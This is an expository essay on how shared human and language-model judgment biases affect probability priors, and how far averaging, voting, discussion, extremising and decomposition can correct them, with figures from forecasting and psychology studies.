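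Many of the experts with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. At a constant rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of another would be 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures are very close to the median forecasts. This may be a coincidence, but forecasts that low leave almost no room for AI to raise the rate of solutions. Some experts thought 2027 and 2030 were almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize. So part of the error may come from how people read the question.

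FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, doesn't have this complication. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert on the same panel expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was already 94% by September 2026. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was also too low. One reason Todd gives is a case of exponential growth bias: not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

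Other groups did better or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a coding benchmark (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and later revised this to about 75%.

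A model trained on the superforecasters in 2022 would therefore have copied a large error, and one trained on the newsletter's readers a much smaller one. Before the results came in, designers would have had little reason to prefer the readers, and the superforecasters had better credentials.

### Why past data may not correct the error

Suppose one hypothesis is that a trend will continue, and another is that it will continue until the end of this year and then break. Both give the same probability to everything that has happened so far, so the data terms cancel, as they did for the huskies on snow, and the hypotheses' relative probability depends only on the prior. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about prediction in general in 1955. He defined "grue" to apply to anything examined before a certain date if it is green, and to anything else if it is blue. Every green emerald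 examined before that date is also grue, so the observations until then fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green".

Todd faced a choice of this kind in early 2025. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the old one. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

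If trends of a certain kind have a 1 in 20 chance of breaking in any year, the log odds of "no break next year" against "a break next year" should be 2.9 nats. Judges who put the chance at 1 in 100 set them at 4.6 nats. Nobody can detect the extra 1.7 nats as a mistake from a trend that hasn't yet broken, and its steady history may even seem to support the judges' estimate.

The histories of other trends can help if Z includes a general claim about how often trends break. Suppose the data cover 20 trends for ten years each, with 10 breaks in those 200 years. A version of Z that puts the yearly chance of a break at 1 in 20 then fits the data 8.3 nats better than one that puts it at 1 in 100, which is enough to overcome a moderate bias in the prior. But someone has to decide which trends are similar enough to count, and people who think AI resembles no earlier technology will disagree about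 that with people who think it resembles electricity.

### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias in 2006, called the reversal test. Suppose someone thinks that raising people's intelligence would have bad consequences overall. To apply the test, we ask them whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is about the best possible. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they owe an explanation. If they have none, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect bias.

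Some explanations are good ones, such as that evolution may have settled on a value that is hard to improve, or that the change itself may be disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test to deal with some of these. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, and people offset it with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. A person who would not put the chemical back to stop this evidently doesn't mind the higher level, so if they object to raising intelligence today, they may be objecting to change itself.

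The philosopher Jacob Nebel replied in 2015 that favouring the status quo can be fully rational. For instance, people may have reason to preserve a valuable thing even if they could replace it with something slightly better. If so, someone can fail the reversal test without making a mistake.

The test doesn't apply directly to forecasts. The belief that any change to a quantity would be for the worse is suspicious, because the present value is seldom the best one. But it is reasonable to think that a large rise and a large fall next year are both unlikely, because most quantities change slowly.

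A similar test could work for claims that don't depend on the date. Judges might read some evidence about whether people get as much done in a four-day working week as in a five-day one. Half read that an imaginary country has a five-day week, and half that it has a four-day week. Both groups learn that its government chose by lottery, so the current arrangement is no evidence of what works. If 45% of the first group and 60% of the second accept that people get as much done in four days, the difference is 0.6 nats in log-odds, and only the described status quo or chance could have produced it. The test would probably miss part of the bias, since judges who work five days a week would be influenced by their own schedule in both groups.

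Evans and his colleagues used a similar design to study belief bias. They kept the form of an argument and changed its subject to make the conclusion more or less believable. Designers could do this with short inferences from Z and check whether readers' predictions change when the logic hasn't.

### Results for language models

There is little direct evidence about status quo bias in language models. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, elements meant to trigger a bias lowered the three models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, but these averages combine status quo bias with the other judgment biases. On opinion questions, the same models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% by chance. In a test that copied Samuelson and Zeckhauser's layout, with the status quo always first, a preference for the first option could therefore look like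 status quo bias.

For belief bias, Itzhak and colleagues scored valid and invalid arguments separately, and positive scores again mean human-like errors. Before instruction training, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero, but this doesn't necessarily show good reasoning, because a model that answered at random would also score zero. After instruction training, T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments and 0.39 on invalid ones. OLMo scored 0.53 on invalid arguments but −0.32 on valid ones, where it leaned the opposite way from people. Training such a model to imitate human prediction judgments would teach it the human bias in place of its own.

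## What averaging and voting across judges can correct

Averaging is the simplest remedy for errors of judgment, but how much it helps depends on how far the judges' errors agree.

### The error of an average

Suppose n judges report the log probabilities of many hypotheses, in nats. Their reports are too high by b on average, which is the shared bias. Around that average, each judge's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and any two judges' errors on the same hypothesis have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of the judges' average is then

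b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The table shows this error when b is 1 and σ is 2.

| Number of judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.76 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.40 | 2.20 |

If the judges' errors are unrelated apart from a shared bias, averaging a hundred judges removes nearly everything except that bias. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging a hundred judges reduces the spread only as much as 3.3 independent judges would, and adding more makes almost no difference. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.3. A designer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from judges with different backgrounds than from more judges of the same kind.

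With unlimited judges, the remaining error is b² + ρσ². The bias b is the same for every hypothesis, so even if judges overrate them all by 1 nat, the ranking doesn't change. Designers could also estimate b from hypotheses whose truth they know and subtract it. The ρσ² term comes from errors that judges share but that vary between hypotheses. For example, most judges might overrate theories that make a good story and underrate theories in unfamiliar language. Even if these errors averaged to zero over all hypotheses, the wrong one could still rank first.

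*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a new way for people's errors to become correlated, through many of them privately consulting the same AI system. The paper is about forecasters, but judges of hypotheses could do the same without ever meeting. If this raised the correlation ρ from 0.1 to 0.3, the error of a hundred judges would rise from 1.44 to 2.23.

### When a majority is right

The Marquis de Condorcet published the matching result for votes in 1785. If judges vote independently between two answers and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each judge has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each judge is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. When each has a 40% chance of being right,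 the majority is right 25% of the time in a group of 11 and 2% of the time in a group of 101.

The condition has to hold for the particular question, not just on average across questions. If nearly all the judges are right on the same 70% of questions and wrong on the same 30%, the majority is right on only about 70%, however many judges vote.

American football fans are an example of a crowd that fails the condition. A point spread is the number of points by which the favourite has to win for a bet on it to pay. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had fans bet more than $20,000 over a season, against spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The crowd chose favourites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew about the disadvantage. This bias grew as the bettors gained experience over the season. Simmons and colleagues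 suggest that the bettors explained their wins and losses in ways that encouraged them to keep trusting their intuition.

Changing the question did help. When the crowd estimated the difference in points between the two teams, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Perhaps people who have to choose a side only ask themselves which team is better, while making an estimate leads them to think about the margin. Barnes's pairwise comparisons may have the same drawback, since they also require a choice. But estimates may help less there, because football fans know what a seven-point win looks like, and few people have a comparable sense of a hypothesis that is 7 nats less plausible than another.

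### Groups that enlarge a bias

Judges could also discuss a hypothesis before answering. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed research on whether groups are less biased than individuals. It found fewer than 30 studies, covering 15 biases, and seven of the biases had only one study each. Discussion increased bias somewhat more often than it reduced it or left it unchanged, but there was no clear pattern.

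Kerr and colleagues explain the mixed results with a model of how groups reach decisions. When nobody can demonstrate which answer is right, as on many questions, the group tends to adopt the view that most members held at the start. Discussion then has much the same effect as a vote, making a common answer more common whether or not it is right. This fits their finding that groups made more conjunction errors than individuals when the individual error rate was high, and fewer when it was low.

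On other questions, such as mathematics problems, one member can demonstrate the answer to the rest. In the extreme case, which psychologists call "truth wins", the group gets the answer right if even one member does. If 11 people each have a 15% chance of getting the Linda problem right, as in the version where 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the conjunction, a majority of them would be right 0.3% of the time. If truth wins, the group would be right 83% of the time, which is the chance that at least one member gets the answer.

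### Linda in pairs and threes

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the Linda problem to 361 students who were not studying psychology. The students saw only the two critical statements. Some worked alone, and others could talk with one or two partners before answering individually. Some received $2 whatever they answered, and others received $4 only if they were right. The first three rows of the table show how many chose the conjunction. The last two rows are calculated from the error rates of students who worked alone.

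| | Flat payment | Payment for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| After talking in pairs | 48% | 13% |
| After talking in threes | 26% | 10% |
| Three people who vote without talking | 62% | 25% |
| Three people, if truth always wins | 20% | 4% |

Without a reward for accuracy, a vote among three students would have been wrong slightly more often than a single student. Discussion in groups of three cut the error rate by more than half. The groups didn't quite match the "truth wins" figure, so students who saw the answer did not always convince their partners. In three of the 29 groups, one person was right at the end and the other two were wrong. No group ended with two right and one wrong. This may mean that two people can convince a third more easily than one can convince two, though the numbers are small.

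The result doesn't depend on one exact description of Linda. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, also reports on 433 people who read a description that accidentally left out the word "single". With a flat payment, 32% made the error alone and 11% in groups of three.

Paying students for accuracy instead of a flat amount also moved the error rate from above one half to below it, which would have changed the result of a large vote from wrong to right. Designers could pay judges for obeying the conjunction rule, since the correct answer follows from logic, but they can't pay for accuracy on most hypotheses, because nobody knows which ones are true.

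### What one judge can demonstrate to another

Discussion can therefore correct errors that averaging leaves in place. An average gives the one student who answers the Linda problem correctly the same weight as everyone else. In a conversation, that student can point out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the others can check the argument.

Kerr and colleagues list the conditions for this, taken from work by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis. The members need a common standard for judging answers and enough information to find the right one. Members who missed it must be able to recognise it when they hear it, and whoever has it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Several errors about hypotheses seem to meet these conditions. A judge can show on paper that the parts of a hypothesis have received more probability than the whole, or work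 through a base-rate problem with counts.

A judge who suspects that colleagues like a theory because it is well written has nothing comparable to show them, and neither does a judge who thinks everyone expects too little change. The majority's view will probably prevail in these cases, and discussion could increase the bias.

When a group discusses a question, its members judge answers by a standard they all accept, which may be wrong. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo's inquisitors, who thought it plainly correct that everything revolves around the earth, despite his evidence that Jupiter has moons. Experts who share a mistaken theory could "demonstrate" its consequences to a doubter in the same way.

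A drawback of discussion is that group members no longer give independent answers. Suppose 99 people have a shared bias b of 1 and uncorrelated errors with a σ of 2. They form 33 groups of three, and each group counts as one judge with the same σ. The squared error of the average falls from 1.04 to 0.37 if discussion halves the shared bias, but rises to 1.12 if discussion leaves the bias unchanged. When there are many judges, discussion does little harm unless it increases the bias.

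### The surprisingly popular answer

Some methods are designed to find the knowledgeable minority without a discussion. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give the same answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but also expect most people to say yes. Suppose 65% say yes and predict on average that 80% will, while 35% say no and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 76.5%, but only 65% said yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method selects it even though most people said yes.

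This could work for the Linda problem. Suppose the 58% who choose the conjunction expect 80% of people to choose it, and the 42% who correctly choose "bank teller" expect 60% to choose the conjunction. The average prediction for the conjunction is 71.6%, which is higher than the actual 58%, so "bank teller" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. But if 85% choose the conjunction, as Tversky and Kahneman found, and each group makes the same prediction as before, the average prediction is 77%. The conjunction is then more popular than predicted, so the method selects it instead.

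The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than judges predicted. It needs a minority who know better and whose predictions of the vote reflect that knowledge. If nobody notices a bias, the predictions can't reveal it. Suppose 90% of judges prefer a false hypothesis because it reads well, and the other 10% prefer its rival for unrelated reasons. If everyone expects a split of 80 to 20, the method picks the false hypothesis. It can also pick a fringe belief, such as that a design for a perpetual-motion machine would work, if people expect 1% of judges to hold it and 3% do.

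### Pushing probabilities towards the extremes

Extremising moves an average probability further from 50%. This makes sense when judges hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, and two judges each have one independent piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces should multiply the odds, which gives 84%. Extremising the average by doubling its log-odds also gives 84%.

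Extremising can correct a shared bias towards 0.5. In Costello and Watts's model, for example, if a claim has a probability of 0.05, random misreading raises its average estimate to 0.14. Multiplying the log-odds of that estimate by 1.62 brings it back to 0.05. But extremising can't correct which of two claims is rated more probable. If the average estimate for a conjunction that includes this claim is 0.15, the same multiplication gives 0.057, which is still higher than the 0.05 for the claim alone.

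If the shared bias favours the wrong answer, extremising increases the error. When judges give a false hypothesis a probability of 60%, doubling the log-odds raises it to 69%. In a search, doubling the false hypothesis's lead in log-odds also doubles the data needed to overcome it.

How far to push the average towards 0 or 1 therefore depends on whether the judges are too cautious or too confident, and designers can find this out only by testing them on questions with known answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for the probabilities of events on a prediction market. He scored forecasts by their average squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. On 94 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended, the average of all 15 models scored 0.313. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities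 is a mild form of extremising, because it gives confident forecasts more weight. For the ten larger models, it scored 0.360, compared with 0.312 for the ordinary average.

A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so these models would have scored better with less confident forecasts. Douven also fitted a regression to 160 earlier questions with known outcomes. The regression combined the 15 forecasts and scored 0.241. It gave nine models negative weights, so its forecast fell when theirs rose. A record of outcomes can therefore make a model's consistent errors useful, although here the regression scored only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

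### Repairing incoherent judgments

Designers can also adjust a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set, which is the one that obeys the rules of probability and requires the smallest total squared change. If a judge gives 0.7 to the claim that a bus is usually late and 0.5 to the claim that it isn't, the nearest coherent answers are 0.6 and 0.4.

This adjustment can't increase the total squared error, because both possible truths are coherent, and moving to the nearest coherent answers brings the judge closer to both. If the bus is usually late, the correct answers are 1 and 0, and the squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32. If it isn't, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The improvement is the same in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

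The adjustment can also make correct or nearly correct judgments worse. In the experiment on causes of death, one group's estimates for three separate natural causes totaled 73%, while another group estimated 58% for natural causes as a whole. The smallest adjustment that makes these agree lowers each of the three estimates by 3.75 points and raises the estimate for the whole by the same amount, bringing both totals to about 62%. Natural causes account for more than 90% of deaths in the United States, so the adjustment lowers a total that was already too low and only slightly raises an estimate that was much too low.

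The forecasts from Istanbul show that a repaired set of probabilities may not be sensible. On average, forecasters gave a 0.14% probability to a suspension of diplomatic relations and 0.47% to an invasion of Poland together with a suspension. The nearest coherent pair on a log scale is 0.26% for both, which implies that relations could be suspended only if Poland were also invaded. A designer who thinks people usually overrate the longer claim could lower only that estimate. This is a reasonable choice, but the reason for it comes from psychology, and coherence doesn't determine how far to lower the estimate.

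If the judges share a coherent bias, there is nothing to adjust, so priors that consistently favoured good stories would not change.

### Averaging across language models

Recent tests suggest that panels of language models contain far fewer independent opinions than members. Designers may be tempted to use such panels because language models are much cheaper to consult than people.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Across questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. By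 the averaging formula, 30 answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this shared pattern explained a median of only 17% of the variation in a model's average errors between questions. A simple correction fitted to questions with known answers removed the models' overall bias, which corresponds to b, but left the errors specific to each question, which are the ones that would change a ranking. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers separately, but no combination beat the most accurate model.

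These models are small by current standards, but larger ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting could not identify which one.

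Choosing models from different companies doesn't seem to make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that panels chosen for their diversity gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than comparable panels,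 and the difference could be due to chance.

People's errors appear to be less correlated than models' errors. Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the comparison favours people because of how Kohli simulated the human panels. Each panel was ten labels drawn at random from the 100 that people had given to a question, and the majority label among those 100 was treated as correct. An error that most people share would therefore count as a correct answer, so we can't tell from these figures whether people share fewer biases than models do.

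## What breaking a judgment into parts can correct

Judges who overrate a long hypothesis as a whole may still judge its individual claims reliably. If so, asking about each claim separately could correct errors that all the judges share, which averaging their answers would not. Amplification turns this idea into a training method, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes applying repeatedly. A person answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to easier ones, and the model learns to give the combined answer directly. The person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions. The paper's experiments used algorithmic tasks, which have definite answers, unlike most questions about plausibility.

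### One prior judgment, step by step

Suppose Z consists of three claims that explain why a town's buses are late: the depot has moved across town, drivers now start their routes in heavy traffic, and the council won't pay for a new depot. Readers like the story and give it a probability of 40%. Amplification would replace that judgment with several smaller ones.

1. List the claims. A copy of the model splits Z into separate claims and merges any that repeat each other.
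2. Ask how often such claims hold. Another copy estimates how many bus companies have moved a depot recently, without seeing the rest of the story. Say the answer is 30%.
3. Ask how the claims depend on one another. If the depot has moved, there might be a 60% chance that drivers start in heavy traffic. If both are true, there might be an 80% chance that the council won't pay.
4. Combine the answers by rule. The product 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.144, which is 1.0 nat below the readers' 40%.
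5. Train the model to give this answer directly, and repeat. The new model can then treat a text of this length as one part of a longer text.

| Step | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | Effects of story order, repetition and polished prose | Claims missing from the list |
| Ask how often they hold | Base-rate neglect | A poor choice of similar cases; expecting too little change |
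| Ask how they depend on one another | Treating related claims as unrelated | Overrating links that make a good story |
| Combine by rule | Arithmetic errors and the strict conjunction fallacy | Every error in the numbers |
| Train the model | Noise | Every error that most judges share |

The preference for good stories can return when judges consider how the claims depend on one another. People may give a satisfying link such as "The depot moved, so drivers start in traffic" a probability of 75% when it should be 60%. If judges overrate each link by only 0.05 nats, the total for a text of 64 claims is 3.2 nats too high. Judging these links also relies on something like Irving's n-way assumption, because nobody can keep 63 earlier claims in mind while judging the last one.

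Splitting a question further won't correct some errors, because they are already present in the smallest questions. A judge who thinks that trends hardly ever break will think so about a single trend too. But designers can sometimes answer a small question with statistics instead of human judgment. For example, if a transport agency keeps records of depot moves, they can use its figure.

### When splitting an estimate helps people

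Psychologists have tested breaking a judgment into parts mostly on estimates of quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people ten questions, such as how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. Some people estimated the answer directly. Others estimated several parts, which the experimenters' formula multiplied together. The table shows the typical factor by which people were wrong, where 1 means a correct answer.

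| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate through parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, though two of the gains could be chance. It worsened them for three of the four quantities below 5,000. MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. For six very large and uncertain quantities, splitting cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities on which people largely agreed, it raised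 the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

Decomposition works when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The question about Argentine immigrants met neither condition. One of its parts was the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of two.

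The prior probability of a long Z is an extreme and uncertain number, so splitting the judgment should help most there. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have the same trouble with tiny numbers, such as one in 10 million, as with huge ones, but tested only huge ones. Their results also suggest that designers should stop splitting a claim once judges have a reasonable feel for it.

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students estimated probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by giving conditional probabilities that a formula then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the test. The suggested reasons are that combining reduces random error and makes estimates less extreme. Averaging across judges also reduces random error, so this is only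 weak evidence that splitting a judgment into parts corrects shared biases.

Breaking a judgment into parts helps less if people don't know which parts matter. In *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems* (Lichtenstein and MacGregor, 1984), students who listed the relevant factors neglected the base rate as much as students who had no help. A step-by-step procedure improved answers to one problem but not to another. A tutorial worked best, but only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% to the second came within 0.10 of the correct probability. Arithmetic errors were common, but a program would remove those. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989), people learned to design their own decompositions, but false beliefs about the facts they used seriously biased the results.

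### Why the result can be too high or too low

Splitting a hypothesis into alternative ways it could be true tends to raise the total probability people assign to it, as support theory predicts, while splitting it into stages that must all happen tends to lower it. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each at most a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages, and his chance of the nomination was 75% on prediction markets, compared with the 25% implied by two remaining stages at 50% each.

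Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, uses this example to explain why such products are often too low. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages succeeded. They also prefer middling probabilities, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and can list more stages if they want a lower answer. The entry quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use this style of reasoning.

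A small calculation shows how large the first error can be. Suppose a candidate has a one-third chance of being strong and a two-thirds chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 30% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is then 50%. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the chances for the next five stages are 66%, 79%, 86%, 89% and 90%. The chance of passing all six is 18%. Someone who estimates 50% for every stage gets 1.6%, which is too low by 2.4 nats.

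The claims in Z may be related in the same way. If Z follows one school of economics and its first twenty claims are true, that school is probably right about the twenty-first too. Judges who doubt the school have to set that doubt aside when they assess the twenty-first claim, and many won't do so fully.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman accepts these pitfalls but defends the method. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities in his estimate were already conditional on the earlier stages, and that two examples can't show whether a method usually fails. Businesses often multiply estimates for each step between seeing a product and buying it, and Kaufman reports that this works much better than guessing the overall purchase rate.

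Kaufman is right that the multiplication is sound, since it is a rule of probability. But a business can correct its estimates by watching thousands of customers at each step, and nobody can do that for the claims in a new theory. Designers could at least split the same text into five claims and then into twenty, and check whether the totals agree. If the longer list gives a lower total, a search will favour texts that put their content into a few broad claims.

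### Asking seven models both ways

If a person or model is coherent, a direct answer matches the answer through parts. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven recent language models. One question is whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three sources have made reports, and one of them, a gazette, says the plant will stay open. The model doesn't know whether the gazette is careful or careless, but the sources' records give some evidence. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. By the rule of total probability, the overall chance is

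0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The gap between the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts is measured in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

A gap can come from noise, because a model may answer differently when a question is reworded. Potash therefore asked some questions in three wordings. The persistent gap is an estimate of the gap that would remain after averaging over many wordings. It gives extra weight to large gaps and covers fewer questions, so it can exceed the average gap.

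| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Error of direct answer | Error through parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
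| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's persists when the wording changes. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM more. The persistent gap is clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, while the estimates for the other three models are compatible with zero. A fixed correction wouldn't remove the persistent gap, because it varies from question to question.

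The gaps were largest on the questions most like Z, in which several linked claims all had to be true and the evidence was verbal. The average gap on these questions was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the answers it built from parts, as the conjunction fallacy would predict, but Gemini's tended to be lower.

In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with a gap above 0.5 had about two to five times the error of answers with a gap of at most 0.1. This is partly because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Designers can still use the gap to find unreliable judgments without knowing the truth.

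The gap between a model's two answers doesn't show which one to trust. When they were more than 0.5 apart, the decomposed answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Haiku. DeepSeek's errors in these cases came mainly from misjudging the hidden facts, such as whether a source was careful. Always using the decomposed answer would therefore make some models more accurate and others less accurate. Potash used only questions whose correct answers were between 10% and 90%, so the results may not extend to the tiny probabilities of long texts.

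### Scientist AI

Potash's test is directly relevant to Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the research organisation founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that gives the probability of any statement and an Explainer that proposes hidden facts that bear on that statement. The Predictor can answer directly or average its answers over the Explainer's proposals. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, which should make the two answers converge.

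Scientist AI also treats human judgment differently than a learned prior does. Its training data record that an author wrote a claim, not that the claim is true. The Predictor must estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the author wrote it. When a misconception is popular, the system has to explain why people believe it instead of imitating it. The proposed prior favours causal models with short descriptions, whether or not people find them plausible.

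This could avoid copying many human biases, but Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for such a system rather than a finished algorithm. They assume that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people write will usually include facts about the world. But if nearly everyone believes something that nobody has measured, a shared bias may explain their writing as well as the belief being true would. The choice between these explanations then depends on the prior, and nobody knows exactly how strongly a prior should favour short descriptions. Checking for consistency can't settle the choice either, because both routes to an answer can agree and still be wrong.

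### Training repeatedly on a model's own answers

Repeated amplification trains a model on answers that its earlier versions helped to produce. Research on iterated learning is a partial guide to what might happen. In iterated learning, each learner in a chain forms a hypothesis from the previous learner's data, then generates data for the next. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, explain that if all the learners share a prior, follow Bayes' rule and sample their hypotheses from the posterior, the chain converges to the prior, whatever data the first learner saw.

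The bus newcomer's prior gave a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that buses run late on 20% of days and 0.2 to the hypothesis that they run late on 60%. Suppose the second hypothesis is true, and the first learner watches three real days. The learner then picks a hypothesis and uses it to invent three days of data for the next learner, who does the same. The chance of picking the true hypothesis is 46% for the first learner, 29% for the second, 23% for the third and 21% for the fourth. It soon settles at 20%, which is the prior probability, so the real observations no longer have any effect.

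Griffiths and colleagues found this pattern in people. Participants saw two members of an imaginary species of amoeba and chose which four of eight possible amoebae belonged to it. Their choice determined the examples in the next round. Within a few rounds, most choices were categories defined by one feature, such as colour, regardless of the kind of category used in the first round. Only 6 of the 70 possible categories are defined by one feature.

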